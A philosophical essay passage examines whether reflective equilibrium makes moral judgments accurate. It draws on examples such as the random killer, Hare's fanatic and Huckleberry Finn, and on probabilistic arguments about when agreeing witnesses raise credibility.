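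We assess our eyesight in a similar way. We use our eyes to study how eyes work, and we learn that they are reliable in daylight and poor in the dark. This is circular but still informative, because the investigation could have found our eyes less reliable. The results are harder to check in ethics. An optician can compare what a patient reads with the letters on the chart, but people who ask which conditions favour good moral judgment have to rely partly on their moral beliefs. Someone who thinks loyalty matters more than impartiality will trust different judgments than Brink would.

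Defenders of the method often compare it with science. Scientists revise a theory when measurements contradict it, but they also reject a measurement when it contradicts a theory with a lot of other support. Science makes progress even though no single observation or theory is beyond question. Knight points out in a 2017 chapter that a philosopher may drop a confident moral judgment simply because it conflicts with an attractive principle, whereas a scientist who dropped a confident observation because it conflicted with a favored hypothesis would be doing bad science. Scientists are therefore less free to make their theories and observations fit, so it is more impressive when the two agree.

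In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) argue that ethics and science are in the same position because both start from how things seem. They rely on phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless you have a reason to doubt it. If you seem to remember parking in the garage, it's reasonable to believe your car is there. Likewise, if cruelty seems wrong to you, it's reasonable to start from the belief that it is.

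Phenomenal conservatism also offers a way to settle conflicts between judgments. Suppose you rate how strongly each judgment seems true, from 0 to 1. If a claim rates 0.8 and its denial rates 0.6, you should keep the claim, other things being equal. Someone who is sure that it's always wrong to harm a child would have to give up a weaker judgment that it was permissible to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. You might have to give up even a strong judgment if it conflicts with enough others.

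This is a good defence of the method as a reasonable way to form beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs will be accurate. Scientists living in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix* would be wrong about almost everything around them, but Ellis and McBrayer say their beliefs would still be justified, because the world would seem the same to them as it does to us.

T. M. Scanlon argued in 2003 that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method and that its apparent rivals are illusory. Peter Singer, for instance, has suggested setting aside judgments about particular cases and starting from axioms as close to self-evident as possible. But to decide that an axiom is self-evident, you have to think about it and judge that it's true. If you are also prepared to reconsider it if it has appalling consequences, you are already adjusting principles and judgments to each other.

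Singer complains that a method that can absorb every rival is close to empty. Scanlon largely accepts this, but replies that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgments justified in advance or leaving out any class of considered judgments. Some rivals are also harder to absorb, such as the attempts by some philosophers, following Kant, to derive moral principles from what anyone must accept in order to act for reasons at all. And even if Scanlon is right that there is no alternative, it only follows that we should use the method, which could still be inaccurate.

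### When reflection decides what is correct

Constructivists can connect coherence to correctness more directly. On one version, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä attribute to Sharon Street, torture is wrong because the belief that it's wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Coherence makes the belief correct, just as getting the most votes makes a candidate the winner rather than being evidence that the candidate has won.

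Accuracy then depends on whether a person has reached the kind of coherence that counts, rather than on whether coherent beliefs match independent facts. If the correct view is the one Oona would hold after considering every plausible principle, her present view, formed after considering two, is only a guess at where she would end up. By becoming more coherent, she may have moved closer to that view, or she may have settled into one she would abandon after hearing another good argument.

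Constructivists also have to decide whose reflection counts. If each person's own reflection counts, torture could be wrong for you but not for someone with a different set of coherent beliefs. Most philosophers find this hard to accept, since the wrongness of torture doesn't seem to depend on anyone's beliefs about it. Constructivists can avoid the problem by appealing to what everyone would agree to under fair conditions, as Rawls did for justice. But then the coherence of one person's beliefs is weak evidence that they are correct, unless other people would reach the same conclusions.

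### A more modest claim

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, go through eight common objections to the method and conclude that one version of it can survive them all. This version promises less than Brink's. On their account, a set of views is in reflective equilibrium when it meets four conditions:

- The person's judgments, theory and background theories agree and support one another.
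- The theory has virtues such as simplicity, precision and wide scope.
- The final judgments respect the ones the person brought to the process.
- Some of the final judgments have credibility that doesn't come from their fit with the rest.

Equilibrium requires a good theory, so people can't reach it just by calling any consistent list of their opinions a theory. It also requires respect for their judgments, so they can't pick any theory and change every judgment to match. Baumberger and Brun explain in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that people may give up any number of judgments if they have reasons, but they must still be talking about the same subject. If a theory approved of racism and of hurting people for fun, we would conclude that it wasn't a theory of morality.

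The last condition separates this version from coherentism, the view that mutual support is enough to justify beliefs. Beisbart and Brun agree with critics that coherence can't create credibility out of nothing, but think it can increase credibility that is already there. So their view requires some judgments to be somewhat likely to be true before anyone considers how well they fit with others. Philosophers often call this initial credibility, and Brandt disputed whether moral judgments have any. Beisbart and Brun leave open how much coherence could add to it, which is a question for probability theory.

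They also give the method a different aim, which is to understand a subject, and they think the justification it provides need not make beliefs more likely to be true. They accept that its goals can conflict with accuracy, since someone might reasonably choose a moral principle that is easy to apply over one that is more accurate.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä also think the method is best suited to understanding. You can know that it's wrong to bomb innocent civilians even if your principles imply that it's fine, but you won't understand why it's wrong or be able to say how the situation would have to differ for bombing to be permissible. Someone whose principles and judgments agree can do both, and can explain the verdict to other people. Explaining it may improve accuracy indirectly, because others can find a mistake in a reason more easily than in a bare verdict.

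Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Brun turned the method into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). The simulated thinker starts with some judgments, picks the theory that scores best given those judgments, then picks the judgments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The score is a weighted sum of three measures: how well the theory accounts for the current judgments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the current judgments are to the original ones.

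The table gives invented scores for a thinker who can either keep every judgment and accept a complicated theory, or give up a fifth of the judgments for a simpler one.

| | Keep every judgment | Give up a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Theory accounts for judgments | 1 | 1 |
| Theory is systematic | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Judgments are faithful to the original ones | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
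| Total with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

A thinker who cares a lot about a systematic theory gives up some judgments, while one who cares mostly about faithfulness keeps them all. None of the three measures depends on whether the judgments are true, so a high score is evidence of truth only if something else, such as the initial credibility of the judgments, connects them to the truth.

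### More than one equilibrium

If Oona had trusted her metaphysics more than her ethics, she could have given up her views on hard work and economic freedom, kept her belief that tax should provide a good life for everyone, and become a utilitarian. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that this set of beliefs would also have been coherent.

Beisbart and Brun distinguish several ways this can happen. People may start with different judgments, rely on different background theories or care about different theoretical virtues. But even people who agree on all of these can reach different results, because they deal with conflicts in a different order or face a tie between equally good options.

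Suppose you believe that you may flip a switch to make a trolley kill one person instead of five, that you may not push someone in front of it to save five, and that there is no important difference between the two. You can restore consistency by giving up any one of these beliefs. Ellis and McBrayer say you should give up the weakest, or if two are equally weak, the one that fits worse with everything else you believe. They concede that if there is still a tie, the choice is arbitrary. The strength of a judgment can also be partly arbitrary, as the order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment suggest. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium would include the psychology of order effects, so people could correct for them, though in that experiment claiming expertise made no measurable difference to the effects.

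Scanlon responds to the problem of multiple equilibria by looking for where they diverged. If you and I disagree, we can ask whether we began with different judgments, considered different principles or resolved some conflict differently, and then ask who made the better choice. We may find that one of us made a mistake. I don't have to accept that your conclusions are justified just because you followed the method carefully. If we can't find fault with either person's reasoning, Scanlon thinks we should conclude that both views are equally justified. He regards this as a kind of pluralism rather than relativism, since it can be an objective fact that two views are equally well supported.

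Knight considers a single person whose reflective equilibrium changes over time. David Copp objected that if our considered judgments can change while the facts stay the same, they are an unstable standard and can't justify anything. Knight answers that it's reasonable to let people change their minds after hearing new arguments or having new experiences, because no moral view is indisputably better than the rest. If one were, we would want people to stick to it. Realists needn't worry either, because the method is a way of justifying beliefs and doesn't guarantee that they are true. Some complain that the method leaves some choices open, but Knight replies that no method can settle moral questions without relying on someone's judgment.

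Beisbart and Brun add that science has the same problem. Physicists have several rival accounts of what happens when someone measures a quantum system, each better than the others in some respects, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up on scientific justification.

These replies work well if the aim is justification, since two people can both be justified even when at least one is wrong. They are less reassuring about accuracy. Suppose a person could reach either of two equilibria, depending on which conflict they tackled first, and the two give opposite answers to 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. As with the roommate questions, half of the conflicting answers must be wrong if each question has one right answer. The average accuracy of the two equilibria is therefore at most 90%, even if both are right about the other 80 questions. A realist can avoid this limit only by saying, with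 Scanlon's pluralist, that some of the 20 questions have no single right answer.

The two equilibria agree on the other 80 questions, so those answers don't depend on which conflict the person tackled first. This agreement is some evidence that they are correct, but we would also expect it if both routes had started from the same mistaken judgments.

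## The view that a consistent judge can be thoroughly wrong

Reflective equilibrium begins with judgments that people already hold with confidence, so it can bring them closer to the truth only if their confidence is some evidence that those judgments are true. In 1979, Richard Brandt argued that defenders of the method had given no reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A credence level is how confident a person is in a belief, and credibility is how likely the belief is to be true. Without a link between the two, a set of moral beliefs could fit together neatly and still be entirely false.

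Brandt claimed that the coherence of our moral judgments gives us no reason to believe them until someone offers a separate reason to trust at least some of them. Brandt did not claim that the judgments are false.

The problem arises whenever a judge has to decide which of several conflicting beliefs to give up. Any two of the three beliefs about flipping the switch and pushing someone imply that the third is false. If exactly one of the three is false, denying it leaves no errors, but denying a true one keeps the false belief and adds a second error. A judge who chose at random would end up with 4/3 errors on average, which is worse than the one they started with.

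When beliefs conflict, becoming consistent makes you more accurate only if you give up the false one more than half of the time. Ellis and McBrayer advise giving up the weakest belief, which works if weak beliefs are usually the false ones, but Brandt saw no reason to expect that.

### The random killer

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection by imagining someone who judges that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, such as calm and confidence, do not restrict its content, so this judgment can meet them all. The person then follows every instruction of the method, adjusting whatever conflicts with the judgment, and reaches equilibrium still holding it.

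Kelly and McGrath object that the method approves of the killer's belief even though that belief isn't reasonable. They don't rely on the fact that the method can lead people to false conclusions, because good methods of inquiry can do the same. A careful detective, for example, may reasonably accuse the wrong person because someone planted the evidence. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) recount in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that Kelly and McGrath contrast the method with biology. If you start with baseless beliefs about fruit flies and then study the flies by the best scientific methods, you will have to correct those beliefs.

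This is the more damaging charge for someone interested in accuracy. A method that sometimes leads to reasonable mistakes can still provide good evidence. But if a belief can pass through the method without ever having had anything in its favour, passing gives us no reason to think it true. Kelly and McGrath conclude that only judgments with some prior claim to be reasonable should enter the process. The important task is then to identify those judgments, which the search for equilibrium can't do.

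McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, adds cases that involve no violence. Someone might be sure that pain is bad except on future Tuesdays, an example from Derek Parfit. Someone else might deny that "morally better than" is transitive, and so see nothing to repair in a circular ranking. McPherson also imagines Joe, who revises his beliefs in a bizarre way. Joe notices a conflict between his judgments about capital punishment, responds by forming a new belief about the value of art, and on reflection thinks this was sensible. Some real people keep committing the gambler's fallacy, and a sound argument against it may not persuade them. McPherson reports losing money as a teenager by betting on a probability puzzle after a friend had clearly explained the right answer.

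One repair would be to allow only reasonable starting points and reasonable revisions, which would exclude both Joe and the killer. But almost everyone who thinks ethics can make progress would agree to this, since disputes about method in ethics are largely about what counts as reasonable. McPherson therefore considers the repaired method close to vacuous.

### Would the killer's belief survive?

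Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that Kelly and McGrath describe a process that lets people keep a favourite belief and adjust everything else to fit it. In a wide equilibrium, the killer's view would have to be at least as plausible as its rivals, including those held by people the killer regards as equals or experts. The belief in random killing conflicts with human rights, the Golden Rule and many judgments about particular cases, and it's very hard to think of an argument for it with only credible premises. So however confident the killer was at the start, the killer's other commitments would outweigh this belief. Rechnitzer and Schmidt can't prove that the belief would never survive, but they think it extremely unlikely.

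If it did survive, they would not count that against the method, since some principles of modern physics also seem absurd at first. Someone who had really brought random killing into a wide equilibrium could explain why our objections failed, and the belief would be reasonable for that person. The rest of us could reach a different equilibrium and act on that. They concede that the method doesn't guarantee true results.

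The argument that other commitments would outweigh the belief is convincing when the person is ordinary apart from one monstrous conviction. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that the argument rests on assumptions about the moral commitments people actually have. If the killer also believes that strangers' lives are worthless, that rights are a superstition and that a society decays unless its members live in fear, random killing fits these beliefs well, and the pressure towards coherence would favour keeping the belief that supports it.

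Knight replies that science has the same weakness. A researcher with an unshakeable commitment to creationism may appear to follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, and nobody blames scientific method for that. The comparison is fair up to a point, since no method can help people who refuse to let it change their minds. But fossils exist whatever the creationist believes, so the creationist has to keep explaining them away. The killer may have no such conflicting evidence to explain away if all the killer's other judgments are equally warped.

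Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, tries to show that the killer's position undermines itself. Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium presumably thinks people ought to use it, but a rule that people must kill at random in every crowd would leave everyone too frightened to make considered judgments. This argument may rule out widespread killing, but a rule that demanded one secret killing every ten years would leave people calm enough to make such judgments. Edward wonders in a footnote whether reflective equilibrium could still allow evil principles for unusual situations.

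### Screening the starting judgments

Since the trouble comes from the starting judgments, an obvious remedy is to screen them. A modest screen would remove contradictions and factual mistakes, but the random killer's belief needn't involve either. A stricter screen would admit only judgments for which the person can give positive reasons. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to use it, because a rule about which moral judgments are reasonable is itself a moral and epistemological claim. People are supposed to decide between such claims after considering all the arguments, so adopting the rule in advance begs the question.

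Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop even Rawls's mild conditions. If people had to leave out judgments about matters in which they have a stake, victims of discrimination might have to ignore their own experience of it. Anger can alert you to an injustice that you would overlook when calm. Like Knight, they would keep hesitant judgments. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who thought otherwise may well have been hesitant.

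Rechnitzer and Schmidt would have people weigh fear, self-interest and doubt while adjusting their judgments, when they can still change their minds about them. This creates a problem for other defenders of the method, because Edward's argument against the killer doesn't work without the rule that people must judge calmly.

McPherson, following Timothy Williamson, points out that the method already requires consistency, whether or not a particular person cares about it, and that philosophers disagree about logic too. He asks why, if the method can impose a contested rule of logic on people who reject it, it can't also overrule someone who doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays. Defenders can answer that without some rule against contradiction there would be no conflicts to resolve, so the method couldn't begin. That is a good reason to treat consistency differently, but a rule can be necessary for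 making your beliefs agree without making them more likely to be true.

### The fanatic and Caligula

In a footnote, Rechnitzer and Schmidt ask whether the random killer would also agree to be killed at random. R. M. Hare, who made a similar question central to moral argument in the 1960s, recognised that it doesn't always expose an inconsistency, though many people would expect it to.

Hare held that if you judge it right to treat someone in a certain way, you must accept the same treatment for anyone in a relevantly similar position, including yourself. Most people who favour persecution do so because they assume they won't be the victims, and they back down when they imagine changing places. Hare's fanatic still applies his principle to everyone, including himself. The standard example is a Nazi who believes that all Jews should die and who, on learning that his own parents were Jewish,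 sincerely accepts that he and his family should die too. Hare concluded that this kind of argument cannot refute a fanatic, but he took comfort in thinking that real fanatics are rare.

In 1981 Hare offered a stronger answer. If the fanatic fully imagined what his victims would go through, he would come to want, as strongly as they do, not to suffer that way in their place. His original desire could then outweigh theirs only if it was stronger than all of them combined. This argument may well move some fanatics, but it requires them to settle what is right by comparing the strength of desires. A fanatic who thinks that right and wrong have nothing to do with what people want can refuse the comparison without contradicting himself.

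Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who makes no pretence of impartiality. This Caligula values torturing people for fun, knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error and has no other value that conflicts with this one. Unlike the random killer, who was a problem for a method that real people use, he is a problem for the idea that perfect coherence would be enough to make someone moral. Gibbard was arguing against Christine Korsgaard's Kantian view that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to valuing other people's humanity. On her view, a coherent Caligula is impossible, because his own agency commits him to a value that forbids torture. If Gibbard is right that such a person is possible, Caligula could examine his values for ever and find nothing to correct.

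Sharon Street agrees with Gibbard that a consistent Caligula is possible. As a constructivist, she accepts that his reasons depend on his own values, so he has reason to torture people and makes no mistake by his own standards. But she thinks our values give the rest of us every reason to condemn him and lock him up.

This reply keeps the link between coherence and correctness only by making correctness relative to the judge. If you asked a perfectly coherent Caligula how to treat a prisoner, his coherence would give you no reason to follow his advice unless you already shared his values. Most people who consult a moral judge want to know more than what follows from the judge's own values.

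We also learn little from the example about what happens to imperfect people as they become more coherent. A real sadist usually has some affection for somebody, and could become more coherent by giving up either the cruelty or the affection.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett 1974) uses the hero of Mark Twain's novel as an example of someone who faces this sort of choice. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather".

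Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only one he has now. Then two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor handing Jim over. They come from his principles about property, honesty and gratitude, and against them he has only sympathy, which Bennett treats as a feeling rather than a judgment about what he ought to do. It never occurs to Huck that one person can't own another, so his moral verdict, though wrong, is consistent with the rest of his morality. The only inconsistency is between that verdict and what he does, and if he had removed it by following his principles, Jim would have gone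 back to slavery.

Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues against James Montmarquet's view that Huck deserves no praise because he didn't believe he was doing the right thing. Whoever is right, Huck's conduct was better than his judgment about what he should do.

Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who oversaw the murder of millions of Jews. In a speech, Himmler praised SS generals for carrying out the killings and having "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler felt sympathy for the victims and overrode it to follow his principles, and links this conflict to his nausea and stomach cramps. If so, Himmler stuck to his principles when Huck was too weak to, and he acted far worse as a result.

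Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* shows that Himmler probably did not struggle between sympathy and principle. In the same speech, Himmler said that decency was owed "to those of our own blood and to no one else", and that it would be a crime to worry about the victims. He was already writing about his stomach pains in 1928, long before the murders, and blaming them on the strain of self-discipline. Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt sympathy for the people he had killed. If he felt none, he is a clearer example of a consistent judge who is thoroughly wrong, because he had no feelings for his victims that conflicted with his principles.

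Bennett's third example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, whose morality Bennett considers even worse than Himmler's. Edwards held that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. He reasoned that because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against God is infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. He added that the saints in heaven would rejoice at seeing this torment, since it wouldn't be fitting to pity people whom God doesn't pity. Pity might have made Edwards doubt a premise, but he had brought his view of pity into line with the rest of his theology.

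### Could Huck have reasoned his way out?

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can say that Huck never tried their method. He considered only the principles he had learned in rural Missouri, and when they became unbearable he gave up on morality instead of revising them. Bennett thinks he should have tested his principles against his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this in the First World War, when the sight of a man choking in a gas attack helped turn him against the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque". A mother may be wrong to let sympathy keep her screaming child from the doctor, and Bennett thinks it was right to fight in the Second World War despite horrors that might have turned a soldier into a pacifist. So sympathy and principles can each correct the other, which is close to what Rawls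 recommended.

Holton also thinks that Huck had more moral beliefs to draw on than Bennett allows. When Twain read the episode to audiences on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". He introduced the scene as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience. On Holton's reading, Huck's loyalty to Jim was already a moral motive that Huck himself could recognise, and his conscience would have tormented him whichever choice he made. Twain wrote the extra line about ten years after the novel, so Bennett could still be right about the original Huck. But if Holton is right, Huck had moral beliefs both for and against helping Jim, and could have made them consistent by giving up either set.

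Rechnitzer and Schmidt say that several weak commitments can together outweigh a strong one, and they expect the random killer's belief to be outweighed this way. The table applies the same idea to the killer and to Huck, adding up invented strengths from 0 to 1.

| | An ordinary person with one monstrous belief | Huck, on Holton's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The isolated belief | I must sometimes kill at random (0.9) | I must not betray Jim (0.9) |
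| Beliefs that conflict with it | People have a right to live (0.8); treat others as you want them to treat you (0.7); these strangers have done nothing wrong (0.8) | Jim is Miss Watson's property (0.9); stealing is wrong (0.8); Miss Watson never harmed me (0.7) |
| Total strength of those beliefs | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Belief the person gives up | I must sometimes kill at random | I must not betray Jim |

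The procedure removes the belief that fits badly with the others, which is a terrible belief in the first person's case and the best belief Huck has in his. Whether this makes the judge more accurate depends on whether the other beliefs are right.

A wider search might have saved Huck by introducing him to arguments against slavery. But the advice to consult people you regard as experts would have been risky where he lived. Holton quotes Twain's recollection that, in his Missouri boyhood, the newspapers printed nothing against slavery and the preachers taught that God approved of it. Yet when Twain, at ten, saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him, it seemed "somehow wrong". Twain believed the man had the right to do it and couldn't explain why it seemed wrong. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's case for keeping hesitant judgments is strongest here, because a child who admitted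 only confident judgments would have had to discard this one.

### Good practice or evidence

The replies make a strong case for reflective equilibrium as good practice. People who look for rival principles, listen to objections and notice when a rule makes them feel sick have more chances to discover a mistake than people who never examine their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone whose judgments cover only a few cases and openly contradict one another typically has a less credible view than someone who has worked through the method. That is plausible, but much of the added credibility may come from the new arguments and experiences the person meets along the way rather than from the coherence of their final views. Edwards's views were already coherent, and he would have needed more of those arguments and experiences.

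It is harder to say whether coherence is also evidence of correctness. The killer, the fanatic and Caligula show that a coherent judge can be wrong, but coherence would still be evidence if judges with accurate views reached it more often than judges with bad ones. A medical test is useful even if it sometimes gives a healthy person a positive result, provided that it does so less often than for a sick person. Three imaginary people don't show whether coherence meets this condition. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's claim that the killer's belief would almost never survive is the right kind of reply, but it rests on their impression of what most people believe and assumes that most of those beliefs are sound.

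The critics depend on similar assumptions. Bennett calls a morality "bad" when he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own is better. We can tell that Huck's conscience misled him because we are confident that slavery is wrong. Kelly and McGrath can accept this, since they think that some moral judgments are more reasonable than others and object only to the idea that coherence makes them so. Brandt couldn't use these examples so easily, because someone who doubts that confidence in any moral judgment is a sign of its truth has no right to be sure that the random killer is mistaken.

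If some judgments start with a little credibility, as Beisbart and Brun's version of the method requires, Brandt's objection is much weaker, and the question is how much agreement among those judgments can add to their credibility. Adding up the strengths in the table treats Huck's three beliefs about Miss Watson as three separate reasons. But he learned to see Jim as property, and helping him as theft, from the same few people, so these beliefs should count for less than their total suggests. His loyalty to Jim came from what he had seen for himself on the raft.

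## When agreement among judgments makes them more likely to be true

How much less Huck's three beliefs about Miss Watson should count depends on where they came from. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that he should hand Jim over, and that each of these beliefs, like his loyalty to Jim, points the right way 60% of the time. If the three beliefs are independent, they outweigh his loyalty, and the chance that he should hand Jim over rises to 69%. If they are one lesson that he learned three times, they count only once, his loyalty cancels them out, and the chance stays at 50%.

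Philosophers have worked out rules for calculating whether agreement among beliefs makes them more likely to be true. These rules treat each belief as a witness's report. A moral judgment is a report that an act is or isn't wrong, and agreement among such reports may or may not be a good reason to believe them.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. If the witnesses' stories match, they are probably telling the truth.

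Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must not have conferred, because it would be absurd if unreliable witnesses could help establish the truth once they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Each report must also have some credibility of its own, however slight. The events in a novel may fit together perfectly, but that is no reason to think they happened.

In 1985, Laurence BonJour accepted the first condition but rejected the second. He argued that if the witnesses really are independent, enough agreement among them can only be explained by their telling the truth, even if they are all known liars. If he were right, this would be a strong answer to Brandt, because moral judgments could start with no credibility and gain it by agreeing with one another.

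### Why agreement can't create credibility

Michael Huemer published a proof against BonJour in 1997 that covers two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson extended it in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) to witnesses who say different things that fit together, such as "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal".

Let A be the claim that some act is wrong, and let E₁ and E₂ be the facts that a first and a second judgment say so. The simple version of the proof has two assumptions:

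- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A). Once you know whether the act is wrong, hearing the first judgment tells you nothing more about what the second will be.
- No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A). Neither judgment, taken alone, makes it any more or less likely that the act is wrong.

It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), so the two judgments together don't change the probability either. To see why, write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds. With conditional independence, you start with the odds that the act is wrong and multiply them by one ratio for each judgment:

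P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(not-A | E₁, E₂) = P(A) / P(not-A) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not-A)

If a judgment has no individual credibility, the judge is equally likely to call the act wrong whether or not it is, so the judgment's ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, however many such judgments agree.

Two judgments are conditionally independent when the facts being judged are the only reason for them to agree. One judgment can still help predict the other. For example, two good witnesses who have never met will often agree because they saw the same event.

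The table shows what happens when ten judgments all say that an act is wrong, starting from a probability of 0.5.

| The ten judgments | Chance that each says "wrong" if the act is wrong | Chance that each says "wrong" if it isn't | Probability that the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and slightly reliable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| One slightly reliable judgment and nine copies of it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
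| Independent but tracking nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Independent but leaning the wrong way | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

In the first row, each judgment multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and odds of 58 to 1 are a probability of 0.98. In the second row, only the original judgment multiplies the odds by 1.5, because the copies would match it whether or not it was correct. In the last row, each judgment divides the odds by 1.5.

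The ten judgments all agree in every row, so you can't tell from their agreement which row you are in. In practice, you will also be unsure whether they are independent. Even if you think there is only a 1% chance that the slightly reliable judgments are copies, their agreement makes the act 74% likely to be wrong, rather than 98%. This is because ten independent judgments this reliable would all agree in only about one case in 160, while copies always agree, so unanimity is a strong sign of copying. If your intuitions agree about case after case, they are either much more reliable than 60% or not independent.

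Olsson thinks that if one witness has only a tiny influence on another, their agreement still supports what they say, though less than it would without that influence. If witnesses are never wrong, their agreement adds no support, because you could already believe any one of them.

### BonJour's liars

BonJour's claim about habitual liars still sounds plausible, and it is partly right. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche imagines a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Several witnesses independently accuse one of them, Smith. Each witness is as likely to always lie as to always tell the truth. It seems the witnesses must be right, since liars would probably have accused different people.

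They are probably right, but these witnesses don't satisfy the second assumption of the proof. A truth-teller accuses Smith if Smith is guilty. If Smith is innocent, a liar picks at random among nine innocent people, so accuses Smith one time in nine. One accusation therefore raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, a second raises it to 0.9, and a third to 0.99. An accusation would leave the probability at 0.1 only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

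Agreement among witnesses like that doesn't make their testimony more likely to be true. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche quotes Tomoji Shogenji's explanation that two effects cancel out. As more witnesses agree, they become less likely to all be telling the same lie, but also less likely to all be truthful. Three such witnesses are 729 times as likely to all be lying as to all be telling the truth.

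Roche suggests that BonJour used "no credibility" to mean that a report is no more likely to be true than false, not that it leaves the probability unchanged. If so, BonJour and Lewis could both be right. Agreement can be good evidence even when most of the witnesses are liars. If 80% of the witnesses in the Smith case were liars, one accusation would raise the probability of guilt only to 0.2, but five would raise it to 0.86.

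Agreement among people who are usually wrong can support their answer only if there are many ways to be wrong. If the question is whether an act is wrong or permissible, there is only one wrong answer, so everyone who is mistaken gives it. Suppose five independent people who get such questions wrong 80% of the time all say that an act is permissible. Starting from even odds, the chance that they are right is about one in a thousand. If each of them is instead as likely to be always right as always wrong, their agreement doesn't change the odds.

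Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when a moral question has many possible answers. If ten people independently say that fair compensation for a broken promise is $60, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake, unless something such as a familiar price suggested that figure to them.

Roche mainly argues that coherentists can accept Lewis's condition. They think that only other beliefs can justify a belief, but they can accept that an unjustified belief may be a sign of the truth. BonJour's own example was Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to think he is clairvoyant. Coherentists say his belief is unjustified, yet anyone who knew about his gift would be wise to bet that the belief is true. Roche quotes Olsson's objection that this gives up what was supposed to distinguish BonJour's theory from Lewis's. This dispute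 doesn't affect the question of accuracy, because both sides now accept that agreement makes moral judgments more likely to be true only if the individual judgments have some connection with the truth. Brandt asked defenders of reflective equilibrium to show that connection.

### More coherent but less likely to be true

Moral judgments rarely have exactly the same content. The judgments about the sister's diary and the staff's letters concern different acts but support each other through a principle about privacy. We might still hope for a rule that, other things being equal, the more coherent a set of judgments is, the more likely they are all to be true.

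Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a simpler example than theirs. Jane tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Carl tells you that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more likely to all be true than the first two alone.

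Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this ignores the evidence of Rick's word. The three claims can be more likely after three reports than the two claims were after two. Likewise, if the principle about privacy seems true to a moral judge in its own right, it is like a third witness, but if the judge invented it to tie the other judgments together, it adds a claim that might be false without adding a witness.

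The rule fails even when the reports are included. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) compare two sets of three claims, each reported by a different independent witness. They define a witness's reliability as r = 1 − P(report | false) / P(report | true). A witness with r = 0.5 is half as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true, and one with r = 0.9 is a tenth as likely.

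| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that no claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Initial chance that exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Initial chance that exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
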